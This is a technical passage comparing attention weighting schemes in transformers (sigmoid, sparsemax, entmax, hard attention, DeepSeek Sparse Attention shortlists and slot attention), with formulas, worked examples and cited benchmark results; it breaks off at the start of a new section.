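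### Sigmoid attention: positions that do not compete

In the designs so far, a position's weight still depends on the scores of the others. Sigmoid attention removes this dependence by computing each weight from that position's score alone. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, use

$$w_i = \sigma(s_i - \log n) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + n}$$

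where $n$ is the length of the sequence. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.87, 0.48 and 0.25, which sum to 1.6. If the second score rises to 3, its weight rises to 0.87 and the other two do not change. Under softmax, the same change cut the first weight by more than 40%.

Sequence length still matters. Without the $\log n$ term, the output could grow with every added position, and Ramapuram and colleagues found that large outputs early in training were the main reason earlier attempts at sigmoid attention had performed badly. With the term, each weight is at most $e^{s_i}/n$, so if the scores are bounded, the weights fall towards zero as the sequence grows, much as they do in softmax. Dispersion can therefore occur without competition between positions.

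The table shows average scores on a set of English-language tests.

| Model | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| The same, with an extra normalisation | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens, with an extra normalisation | 59.0 | 59.6 |

Sigmoid attention was slightly unstable at 4,096 tokens until the researchers rescaled the attention layer's output to a standard size. The rescaling brings back some competition because, with the output's size fixed, a larger contribution from one position leaves less room for the others. The first row is therefore the clearest evidence that a language model can do without competition between positions. However, it comes from a fairly small model and short texts, and Gu and colleagues' result at that size was slightly less favourable.

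In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) compared softmax and sigmoid heads in models with 124 million parameters and 12 heads per layer. They made 0, 3, 6, 9 or all 12 heads sigmoid and trained five models for each mix. On web text like that used in training, perplexity was 21.26 with softmax only, the same with 3 sigmoid heads, and 21.79 with sigmoid only.

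The differences were much larger on other kinds of text. The all-sigmoid model did better on scientific papers from arXiv (76.9 against 105.0) and on medical papers (47.2 against 64.3), while the all-softmax model did better on tweets (133.7 against 152.9). Kang and colleagues suggest that competition suits short messages because a few words carry most of the relevant information, whereas technical documents spread it over many positions. If they are right, a fixed total of attention helps with some texts and hurts with others. However, they did not test this explanation directly, and softmax was also slightly better on news articles.

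### Finding the best match without comparing

Sigmoid attention has more difficulty with ranking than softmax does. Suppose a head has to pick the highest of three scores. If the scores are 3, 2 and 1, a steep sigmoid with its threshold at 2.5 lets only the first through. With scores of 6, 5 and 4, it lets all three through, and with 2, 1 and 0 it lets none through. A sigmoid head can find the maximum only if its threshold lies between the two highest scores. A softmax at a low temperature picks the highest score in all three cases, because its weights depend only on the differences between scores.

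The same difficulty appears in Ramapuram and colleagues' theory. An earlier proof that softmax transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences uses a layer that computes the difference between the largest and smallest entries, which sigmoid attention cannot approximate directly. Ramapuram and colleagues replaced this step with a sum of all entries above a threshold, which requires at least four heads instead of two, and proved that sigmoid transformers can approximate the same functions. A network can therefore do what a single head cannot, although the proof does not show how easily training would find such a solution.

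The workspace has a threshold for entry and a small capacity. Sigmoid attention has a soft threshold but no capacity limit, since any number of positions can pass. Ordinary softmax has a fixed total weight but no threshold. Adding a term to the softmax denominator gives soft versions of both limits, but they apply separately to each query in each head, and many positions can still share the total.

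## Sparsemax, entmax and hard attention: losers that get exactly zero

Softmax gives every position some weight, and in a long text the small weights add up. Several other rules give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. These rules are closer to winner-take-all, but most still allow several winners, and in nearly all of them the weights still sum to one.

### Sparsemax

The weights that a head can give to three positions, none of them negative and all summing to one, form a triangle in three-dimensional space. For any number of positions, the corresponding shape is called the probability simplex. A list of scores is usually a point outside this shape. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed, returns the point of the simplex that is closest to the scores:

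$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i (w_i - s_i)^2$$

The closest point often lies on an edge or a corner, where some weights are zero. Softmax always returns a point in the interior.

Finding the closest point amounts to subtracting the same threshold, $\tau$, from every score and replacing negative results with zero. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
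2. Find the largest $k$ for which 1 plus $k$ times the $k$-th highest score is greater than the sum of the $k$ highest scores. The top $k$ positions are the winners.
3. Add up the winners' scores, subtract 1 and divide by $k$. The result is $\tau$.
4. Subtract $\tau$ from every score and set negative results to zero.

With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the test in step 2 holds for one position (2.0 > 1.0) and for two (2.6 > 1.8), but fails for three (1.3 < 1.9). So two positions win, the threshold is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

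The winners still compete with each other. If the second score rises by 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.45 and the first weight falls to 0.55. With more winners, the others would each lose the same amount, whereas softmax takes the same fraction of each weight. With the original scores, the third position has no effect on the others until its score passes 0.4. At a score of 0.5 it gets a weight of only 0.07, because a position's weight grows gradually from zero.

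The drawback of sparsemax, as with a hard gate, is that the losers' scores receive no gradient. The winners' scores still do if there are at least two winners. Martins and Astudillo tried sparsemax in a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It performed about as well as softmax and attended to fewer words.

### A lead that no number of rivals can reduce

A second position gets weight only if it passes the test in step 2, $1 + 2s_{(2)} > s_{(1)} + s_{(2)}$, where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$ are the two highest scores. This simplifies to $s_{(1)} - s_{(2)} < 1$. If the top position leads by 1 or more, the threshold is therefore $s_{(1)} - 1$ and the top position gets a weight of exactly 1, however many rivals it has. Under softmax, a lead of 1 gives the top position a weight of 0.58 against two equal rivals and 0.003 against a thousand.

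Sparsemax belongs to a family of functions called entmax, which *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) introduced. Each member chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_i \left(w_i - w_i^{\alpha}\right)$$

The first term rewards putting weight on high scores. The second is a form of entropy, which rewards spreading the weight, and the parameter $\alpha$ sets how this reward is calculated. The solution is

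$$w_i = \max\big((\alpha-1)s_i - \tau,\ 0\big)^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

where $\tau$ is again the number that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. At 2 it is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, all the weight goes to the highest score. For the same three scores:

| Function | Weight at score 1.0 | Weight at score 0.8 | Weight at score 0.1 |
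|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax ($\alpha$ = 1) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Entmax, $\alpha$ = 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax ($\alpha$ = 2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Entmax, $\alpha$ = 6 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any $\alpha$ above 1 can produce zeros. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020), which uses entmax to choose a model's next word, shows that one position takes all the weight exactly when its score leads every other score by at least $1/(\alpha-1)$. That lead is 2 for an $\alpha$ of 1.5 and 1 for sparsemax. If the top position has a smaller lead over many equal rivals, it shares the weight with them but keeps a fixed part of it. The next table shows its weight against a million equal rivals.

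| Lead | Softmax | Entmax, $\alpha$ = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.000007 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

### Letting each head choose

In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) learned a separate $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 for each head of a translation model. They compared this with softmax and with a fixed $\alpha$ of 1.5 on four language pairs, using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On German to English, softmax and the fixed $\alpha$ both scored 29.8, and the learned $\alpha$ scored 29.9. On English to German, which had by far the most training data, softmax scored 26.0, the fixed $\alpha$ 25.9 and the learned $\alpha$ 26.9. Zeros therefore did not harm translation and may have improved it slightly.

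The learned values of most heads first moved towards softmax, but after about a thousand training steps some heads turned back and became sparser. One head's value fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2. In the part of the model that reads the source sentence, heads settled into two groups, one close to sparsemax and the other between softmax and 1.5. In the part that writes the translation, they formed only one group. Correia and colleagues suggest that heads there have fewer words to attend to and might lose too much by ignoring many of them. The range of learned values suggests that no single kind of competition suits every head.

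### Entmax in long texts

Softmax weights disperse because every position adds to the denominator. Under entmax, a position whose score is below the threshold gets zero weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding such a position leaves the other weights unchanged. The entropy of the weights therefore cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of positions with nonzero weight, however long the text is.

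They also work out the case of $k$ positions tied for the lead, with all the rest lower by the same gap. Each leader gets $1/k$ and the rest get nothing if the gap is at least

$$\frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

Under sparsemax, ten leading scores keep all the weight at any text length if each is at least 0.1 above the rest. To keep a fixed share of the weight on those ten, softmax needs a gap that grows with log *n*. Entmax makes concentration possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the number of good matches grows in proportion to the length of the text, its weights spread out too.

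A fixed $\alpha$ can also make a head too selective. If the scores are random draws from a normal distribution, the distance between the highest and lowest grows with the length of the text, so a head may start ignoring positions that it needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by

$$\delta + \beta (\log n)^{\gamma}$$

before applying entmax with an $\alpha$ of 1.5. The head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the vector at the query's position. A positive $\gamma$ sharpens attention as the text grows, and a negative one flattens it. They call this method ASEntmax.

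In the main test, the model reads a list of pairs, each with a two-token key and a two-token value, and must return the values for four keys. The models were small and trained on sequences of at most 64 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

| Method | Accuracy at 16,384 tokens | Accuracy at 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Softmax, scores multiplied by a learned multiple of log *n* | 90.6% | 26.7% |
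| Softmax with the adaptive multiplier | 85.2% | 21.7% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| Entmax with the adaptive multiplier (ASEntmax) | 99.0% | 95.3% |

The last column shows results at about 1,000 times the training length. Neither exact zeros nor the multiplier alone came close to 95%. At 16,384 tokens, plain entmax was worse than softmax. On a task that required copying the whole input, plain entmax scored 0.2% at 16 times the training length, against 99.4% for softmax. Adding the adaptive multiplier fixed this because the model learned a negative $\gamma$ in every head, which spread attention more widely.

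The 95.3% also depends on how the model represents positions. In these runs, half the heads had no position encoding and the other half used one that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, a combination called NAPE. With rotary encodings, which most current language models use, every method had zero accuracy at 512 tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues also reported the best of several training runs, chosen by accuracy at eight times the training length.

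A later experiment repeated the largest-item task that Veličković and colleagues had used. With 4,096 items, accuracy was 22.6% in the original softmax experiment, 53.4% for entmax with an $\alpha$ of 16 and 62.7% for the best version of ASEntmax. Softmax trained at a temperature of 0.0004 reached 43.4%, which means much of the gain did not require exact zeros. Raising $\alpha$ to 64 reduced accuracy to 28.1%. With $\alpha$ that high, one item tends to take all the weight and the gradient disappears.

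For a more realistic test, they trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, again with NAPE. The table shows how often each model found a number hidden in longer texts, and its perplexity on long scientific papers.

| Method | Number found, repetitive filler, 16,000 tokens | Number found, harder version, 8,000 tokens | Perplexity at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
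| Softmax | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.71 |
| Softmax with log *n* scaling | 75.2% | 14.8% | 12.31 |
| Entmax | 1.2% | 7.2% | 10.07 |
| ASEntmax | 97.4% | 25.4% | 10.01 |

Plain entmax accounted for nearly all the improvement in perplexity but almost none of the improvement in finding the number in repetitive filler. With a modified rotary encoding, however, plain entmax found the number every time at 16,000 tokens, while softmax found it in 75.6% of texts. The modification made the models worse on short texts.

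### A larger test

For *AdaSplash-2* (2026), Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Vasylenko's, trained billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, including texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They used entmax with a fixed $\alpha$ of 1.5, without the adaptive multiplier. The scores below are averages at 32,000 tokens on RULER, the long-text tests described earlier, and on tasks that the model must learn from examples in its input.

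| Position encoding | Test | Softmax | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | RULER | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| Rotary | Learning from examples | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| NAPE | RULER | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| NAPE | Learning from examples | 46.1 | 62.2 |

The benefit carried over to a larger model with NAPE, but with rotary encodings entmax did worse than softmax on RULER. With NAPE, entmax was much better at listing the most frequent words (45.8 against 3.3) and at following chains of variables (27.4 against 7.7). It was worse than softmax at finding a single hidden fact in the hardest version of that test (76.0 against 98.0). This is a little surprising, because exact zeros seem most likely to help with that kind of task. The texts were no longer than the training texts, so they may have been too short for dispersion to hurt softmax on this test. On short texts, the two NAPE models scored almost the same, 53.0 for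 softmax and 53.1 for entmax.

Slow computation has also held entmax back. Computing the softmax denominator takes one pass over the scores, but finding the entmax threshold usually takes a search with several passes. Gonçalves and colleagues start the search from a rough count of how many scores fall into each range, after which one or two corrections are enough. Training then runs at least as fast as with a widely used, optimized implementation of softmax when more than about 60% of the blocks of weights contain only zeros, as often happens in long texts.

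Zeros can save work when the model generates text too, because skipping a position with zero weight doesn't change the attention output. In some tests in *EntmaxKV* (2026), models retrieved hidden facts perfectly while reading less than 0.1% of their stored keys and values. They began to fail around 200,000 tokens, about six times their training length.

### Hard attention and what it can compute

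Hard attention gives weight only to the highest-scoring position or positions, however small their lead. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) reviews two versions that theorists study because they are easier to analyse than softmax. Unique hard attention gives a weight of 1 to the highest-scoring position, or to the leftmost one if several tie. Averaging hard attention divides the weight equally among the tied positions. For scores of 3, 3 and 1, the weights are 1, 0 and 0 under unique hard attention and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under averaging hard attention.

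The difference matters for counting. A transformer with unique hard attention cannot tell whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's than b's, or whether the number of a's is even. Each head passes on the vector of only one position, so a position's new vector depends only on its own old vector and one other per head. With one head per layer, about $n$ different input vectors can become at most about $n^2$ after one layer and $n^4$ after two. Theorists have used this limit to show that a small, fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can reproduce the transformer's computation. Such circuits, which define the class AC⁰, have been proved unable to do either counting task.

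With masking and no position encoding, transformers with unique hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings definable by simple logical statements about which symbols occur and in what order, such as "no b comes before an a". Adding position encodings lets the transformers recognise more languages, such as the set of palindromes.

Averaging hard attention lets a head count because many positions can win together. For example, it can compare the number of a's and b's in one step. If all positions have the same score, and the value is 1 for an a and 0 for a b, the output is the proportion of a's, and the model only has to check whether it exceeds one half. However, everything averaging hard attention can recognise lies in TC⁰, the class of fixed-depth circuits that may also contain majority-vote gates.

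Softmax can imitate this kind of averaging exactly, because it also gives equal weights to equal scores. Theorists have used this to prove that softmax transformers can recognise majorities and correctly matched brackets. Selecting a single position is harder to imitate. If the top one of $n$ positions leads by $g$ at temperature $T$, the other positions together hold at most $(n-1)e^{-g/T}$ of the weight. With 1,000 positions and a lead of 1, a temperature of 0.1 brings this below 5%. A longer text or a smaller lead requires a lower temperature, and no temperature can break an exact tie. Lin and Barcelo say it is unsettled whether softmax transformers can recognise everything that transformers with unique hard attention can.

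These results show what is possible with suitable parameters, but not whether training would find them. A softmax transformer with position encodings can check whether the number of a's is even, but training one to do so accurately is extremely difficult, probably because changing any single symbol changes the answer. Comparing the number of a's and b's is much easier to learn, since few strings have counts so close that one change affects the answer.

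### Training a head with one winner or none

Hard attention is difficult to train because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the highest-scoring position changes and the output jumps. Most theoretical work on hard attention does not involve training models with it.

Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, trained language models with hard attention. The head rounds every entry of its queries and keys to +1 or −1, and each query gives a weight of 1 to the most recent earlier position whose key matches it exactly and attends to nothing else. If no key matches, the head outputs zero.

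Starting training with this rule would fail, because two random keys with 64 entries are identical with a probability of 1 in $2^{64}$, so almost every head would output zero. Brösamle starts instead with a soft substitute, in which the head works backwards from the most recent position and each position takes a share of the remaining weight. During training, this share approaches 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. For the rounding step, the training algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth function of similar shape.

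In a small test, a model trained to recall 8 pairs of symbols recalled 4,096 pairs almost perfectly. When a symbol had several partners, the model answered with the most recent one, whereas a softmax model spread its predictions over the alternatives.

The results for ordinary text were weaker. Models using the hard rule, with up to 834 million parameters, predicted text only as well as softmax models with 55% to 57% as many parameters. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never found a match. Training a smaller model on five times as much text improved its predictions but made it worse at recalling rare phrases. Brösamle attributes part of the gap to the training method. A model that kept the soft substitute throughout, with unrounded queries and keys, did slightly better than softmax, so the substitute itself does not explain the gap.

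Brösamle proves that a transformer of this kind can also simulate an idealised computer with addressable memory if it writes out enough intermediate steps. Having at most one winner per head therefore limits the model much less when it can work in many steps.

### Which rules are winner-take-all

The rules differ in how many winners they allow and in whether they can select nothing.

| Rule | Winners for each query | Weight of the losers | Can nobody win? |
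|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Every position keeps some weight | None is zero | No |
| Sparsemax and entmax | One or more, often with unequal weights | Zero | No |
| Averaging hard attention | One, or all that tie | Zero | No |
| Unique hard attention | Exactly one | Zero | No |
| Latest exact match | One or none | Zero | Yes |

Only unique hard attention meets Maass's definition of a hard winner-take-all gate for every set of scores, and even it needs a rule for breaking ties. Sparsemax and entmax meet the definition when the highest score is far enough above the rest. Brösamle's rule never has more than one winner, but it selects the latest of the exact matches, so position alone decides between them.

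Under every rule except Brösamle's, the weights still sum to one. If three positions each have a score of −4, sparsemax gives each of them one third, as softmax does, and unique hard attention gives all the weight to the first. Heads that use these rules may therefore still need an attention sink, as many did in the version of Softpick whose weights had to sum to one.

Sparsemax also changes its weights gradually, even though it can set some of them to exactly zero. It returns the point of a convex shape closest to the scores, so the weights never change by more than the scores do, in Euclidean distance. Hard attention can change abruptly. If two positions score 3.00 and 2.99, raising the second score by 0.02 moves all the weight from the first position to the second. This switch is as all-or-none as ignition, but it depends only on which score is higher, so a very weak match can win if its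 rivals are weaker.

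## DeepSeek Sparse Attention: one shortlist of positions for all heads

With sparsemax, each head's scores determine how many positions get zero weight, and which ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025, instead selects a fixed number of positions for all the heads in a layer to share. For each query, a small scoring network picks 2,048 earlier positions, and the heads can attend only to those.

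### Scoring every position, then attending to 2,048

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two stages. In the first, a component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier position $s$ for the query at position $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_{t,j}\,\max(0,\ q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has $H$ small heads, separate from the layer's attention heads. Each has its own query $q_{t,j}$, but they all share one key $k_s$ per position. The indexer also computes a weight $a_{t,j}$ from the vector at position $t$, which sets how much head $j$ counts for this query. Suppose two indexer heads have weights 0.7 and 0.3. A position with matches of 2 and −1 scores 1.4, because the negative match becomes zero. A position with matches of 1 and 3 scores 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 and ranks higher.

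In the second stage, the layer keeps the 2,048 positions with the highest index scores, and each attention head applies ordinary softmax to only those positions. Each head computes its own scores for the softmax, so the index score determines whether a position is on the shortlist, but not how much weight it gets.

For the last query in a text of 128,000 tokens, a shortlist of 2,048 positions covers 1.6% of the text. The other 98.4% has no direct influence on that query at that layer, but its content can still reach the query indirectly, through other layers or through shortlisted positions that attended to it earlier. In a text of fewer than 2,048 tokens, the shortlist excludes no positions.

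The shortlist also limits dispersion, because each head spreads its weight over at most 2,048 positions. Veličković and colleagues measured an average score spread of 5.82 in Gemma 7B. With that spread, the top position can hold at most 0.3% of the weight among 128,000 positions, but up to 14% among 2,048. The indexer still has to find the right position among all 128,000.

Over a whole text of that length, ordinary attention compares about 8.2 billion pairs of positions in each head. With the shortlist, each head compares about 260 million, or 3.2%. This is more than 1.6% because early positions have fewer predecessors to exclude. The indexer still compares all 8.2 billion pairs, but each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

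### Training the indexer to imitate the heads

Like other hard selection rules, picking the top 2,048 positions provides no gradient to show which excluded position should have been included. DeepSeek therefore started from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with ordinary attention, and trained the indexer to imitate the attention heads.

First, the researchers froze everything except the indexer. For each query, they added up the weights that all the heads gave to each position and divided by the total, which gave a target distribution $p_t$. They then trained the indexer to minimise

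$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

They then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The main model learned to predict text using only the shortlisted positions, while the indexer was still trained to match the heads' attention weights, but only over those positions. An excluded position has no weight to match, so this stage cannot directly correct the indexer for excluding it.

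DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher than its predecessor. But it had also received the extra training, which could hide a small loss caused by the selection.

### What changes when the heads share a shortlist

If a layer has 128 heads that share one shortlist of 2,048 positions, they can use only those 2,048. If each head could pick its own 2,048, together they could cover every position in a text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek uses a shared shortlist because the hardware works efficiently only if many queries use the same stored keys and values.

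The shortlist is long enough to leave room for positions that matter to only one head. If a position has more than 1/2,048 of the heads' combined weight, it must be among the top 2,048, since 2,048 others with at least as much would add up to more than the total. A single head that gives a position weight $w$ contributes $w/128$ to that position's share of the combined weight. So if the indexer reproduces the heads' combined weights perfectly, the shortlist includes any position that gets more than 6.25% of one head's weight.

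A head that averages over the whole text loses the most from the shared shortlist. It gives each of 128,000 positions a tiny weight, so it has almost no effect on which ones are selected. It then averages over 2,048 positions selected mostly because of other heads' weights. A position's access to one head therefore depends on how much the others attend to it, unlike in an ordinary attention layer.

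### Neighbouring layers choose much the same positions

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortlists of different layers in a model with 30 billion parameters and 47 layers, using 768 texts of 200,000 tokens. Adjacent layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected positions, while early and late layers shared 40% or less. Random shortlists of this size would share only about 1%, so even distant layers' shortlists overlap far more than they would by chance.

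This suggested that many layers could reuse an earlier layer's shortlist. The table shows the model's average score on five long-text tests when only some layers made their own shortlists. In the second column, these layers were evenly spaced. In the third, the researchers chose them by testing which shortlists they could remove with the least harm to the model's predictions. In the last, they used even spacing but trained the model to share shortlists between layers.

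| Layers that make a shortlist | Evenly spaced | Chosen by testing | Evenly spaced, trained to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| One in two | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| One in four | 43.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| One in eight | 35.3 | 46.1 | Not tested |

Without retraining, keeping indexers at evenly spaced layers did considerable harm, despite the high overlap. With 70% overlap, about 600 positions differ, and Bai and colleagues suggest that a few of these can be critical. Choosing layers by the similarity of their attention outputs worked no better. Training solved the problem by teaching each remaining indexer to imitate the average attention of all the layers it served. With one shortlist for every four layers, the model took 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5 to read a text of 200,000 tokens.

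The Chinese company Z.ai, where some of these researchers work, has since used this method in GLM-5.2. Every four sparse attention layers share one indexer, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a length of one million tokens, according to the project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a shortlist of 2,048 positions and a repeating pattern of one layer that selects positions and three that reuse its selection. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that these three layers still compute their own attention but cannot select new positions based on what the model has computed since that selection. Tencent's Hy4 uses the same method.

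*You Only Index Once* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further, using a single shortlist of 2,048 positions for all the heads in the upper 16 of 32 layers in a 4-billion-parameter model. On eight general tests, the model scored about as well as one that attended to every position in those layers. On RULER, it had the best average of the three models tested at 32,000 tokens, though an ordinary transformer did better at 16,000. At 128,000 tokens, the model with the shared shortlist generated text up to 7.6 times as fast as the transformer.

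A layer can also use a slightly outdated shortlist. In *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), each layer attends to the positions that the previous indexer selected, so it does not have to wait for its own indexer to finish.

### DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that handle texts of up to a million tokens. They store compressed entries, each standing for four tokens, and the indexer picks 512 of these in the smaller model, V4-Flash, and 1,024 in the larger one, V4-Pro. The heads also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which the indexer cannot exclude.

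Layers with an indexer alternate with layers that have none. The layers without an indexer store one entry for every 128 tokens and attend to every entry, or about 7,800 entries for a million tokens. A passage left off the shortlist in one layer can therefore still influence the next, but only in a very condensed form. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash has 21 layers with an indexer and 20 of the condensed kind.

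*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) removes the condensed layers and shares shortlists between layers instead. Its first two layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The next 18 form three groups of six, and the upper 20 form five groups of four. The layers in each group share one shortlist, so the model makes only eight shortlists for 38 layers.

| Model | Entries on a shortlist | Tokens they stand for | Layers that share it |
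|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 512 | 2,048 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lower layers | 512 | 1,024 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, upper layers | 512 | 512 | 4 |

The upper half of V4.1-Flash has an additional limit. The first indexer there scores all earlier positions and divides them into blocks of eight. Each block gets the score of its best position, and the top 2,048 blocks form a pool of up to 16,384 positions. A position can therefore enter the pool just because a neighbour in its block scored well. The four later indexers can choose only from this pool. In a text of a million tokens, the first indexer excludes 98.4% of positions from all 20 upper layers for that query, apart from the latest 128 tokens.

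DeepSeek does not use one shortlist for the whole network, and says that sharing so widely limits performance. Sun and colleagues found little loss with 16 layers, but their model was far smaller and they tested its quality only up to 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek's own comparison is also inconclusive, because V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash but has about twice as many parameters and was trained on more text.

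### How close this comes to limited access

A shortlist resembles the workspace more closely than a softmax head does. It holds a fixed number of positions however long the text is, and the rest get no weight. Every head in the layer can use the positions on the shortlist, and so can the heads in several successive layers if those layers share it. A position left off the shortlist is unavailable to all of these heads.

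But each query has its own shortlist. A text of 128,000 tokens requires 128,000 selections in every layer that has an indexer, and a position left out of one selection may be included in the next. Some extensions of DeepSeek's design come closer to the workspace's single capacity. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* predicts which parts of the text the model will need and keeps only those in fast memory. This reduced the stored keys and values to 13.5% of their usual size on average, and accuracy rose slightly. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, the model declares which parts of its context it needs. In V4-Flash, this one declaration limits both what the 21 indexers scan and how much the other 20 layers read.

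The shortlist also has a much larger capacity than the workspace. Its 2,048 tokens can hold several pages of text, even if passages in them contradict each other. The cutoff after rank 2,048 is sharp, but making the list has little effect by itself. Unlike a stimulus that causes ignition, a position that barely makes the list may get almost no weight from any head.

The indexer also has no minimum score, so it fills the shortlist even if every earlier position is a poor match. The learned term in V4's softmax denominators lets its heads produce outputs near zero, but it does not shorten the list.

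The limit exists to save computation. DeepSeek trains the indexer to predict which positions the heads would attend to without a shortlist, so the better the indexer works, the less the shortlist changes the model's output. V3.2 and its predecessor have similar test scores, which suggests that the model gains little from the limit except speed. In global workspace theory, by contrast, the limit determines what the rest of the system receives.

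## Slot attention: receivers competing for each input

In an ordinary attention head, positions compete for one query's weight, and two queries can both put nearly all of their weight on the same position. Slot attention reverses the competition, so the vectors that read from an input compete for shares of its fixed total weight. The method comes from computer vision, where researchers use it to divide an image into objects without giving the network the objects' identities or locations.

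### The algorithm

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method. A slot is a vector meant to describe one object. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location, and these are the inputs. The algorithm then has six steps:

1. Draw the starting slots at random from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the model has learned.
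2. Compute a query from each slot, and a key and a value from each input. The score $s_{ik}$ of input $i$ with slot $k$ is the usual scaled dot product.
3. For each input, apply softmax over the slots. This gives shares $a_{ik}$ that sum to one for each input.
4. For each slot, divide its shares by their total. The resulting weights $w_{ik}$ sum to one for each slot, and the slot takes the weighted mean of the values.
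5. Combine this mean with the slot's previous vector, using a small recurrent network that learns how much of the old vector to keep.
6. Go back to step 2. In training, the model does three rounds.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$a_{ik} = \frac{e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{a_{ik}}{\sum_j a_{jk}}$$

The slots compete in step 3. All of them use the same learned matrices, so any slot can hold any object, and a user can change the number of slots after training. The slots start at random values because, with shared matrices, two identical slots would get identical scores and updates and never come to describe different objects.

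To train the model without labels, Locatello and colleagues added a decoder that turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask. The decoder blends the pictures according to the masks, and the model learns to make the result match the original image.

### An input that matches nothing

Suppose two slots read three inputs. Slot A's scores for the inputs are 2, 0 and −3, and slot B's are 0, 2 and −3, so the third input matches both slots poorly.

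| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot A, softmax over inputs | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| Slot B, softmax over inputs | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.006 |
| Slot A, softmax over slots | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Slot B, softmax over slots | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Slot A, after dividing by its total | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Slot B, after dividing by its total | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Softmax over the inputs, as in an ordinary head, gives the third input less than 1% of each slot's weight. Softmax over the slots instead splits the third input evenly between them, because both slots match it equally. Each slot's shares add up to 1.5, so the third input's share of 0.5 supplies a third of each update. Lowering both of its scores to −100 would not change this split, since it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

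Every input must therefore go to some slot, however badly it fits. Locatello and colleagues intended this, because it keeps the model from ignoring parts of the image. A model that has to reconstruct the whole image needs some slot to account for even the dull parts. Their trained models usually spread a plain background over all the slots, much as the third input splits here.

### Competing to explain

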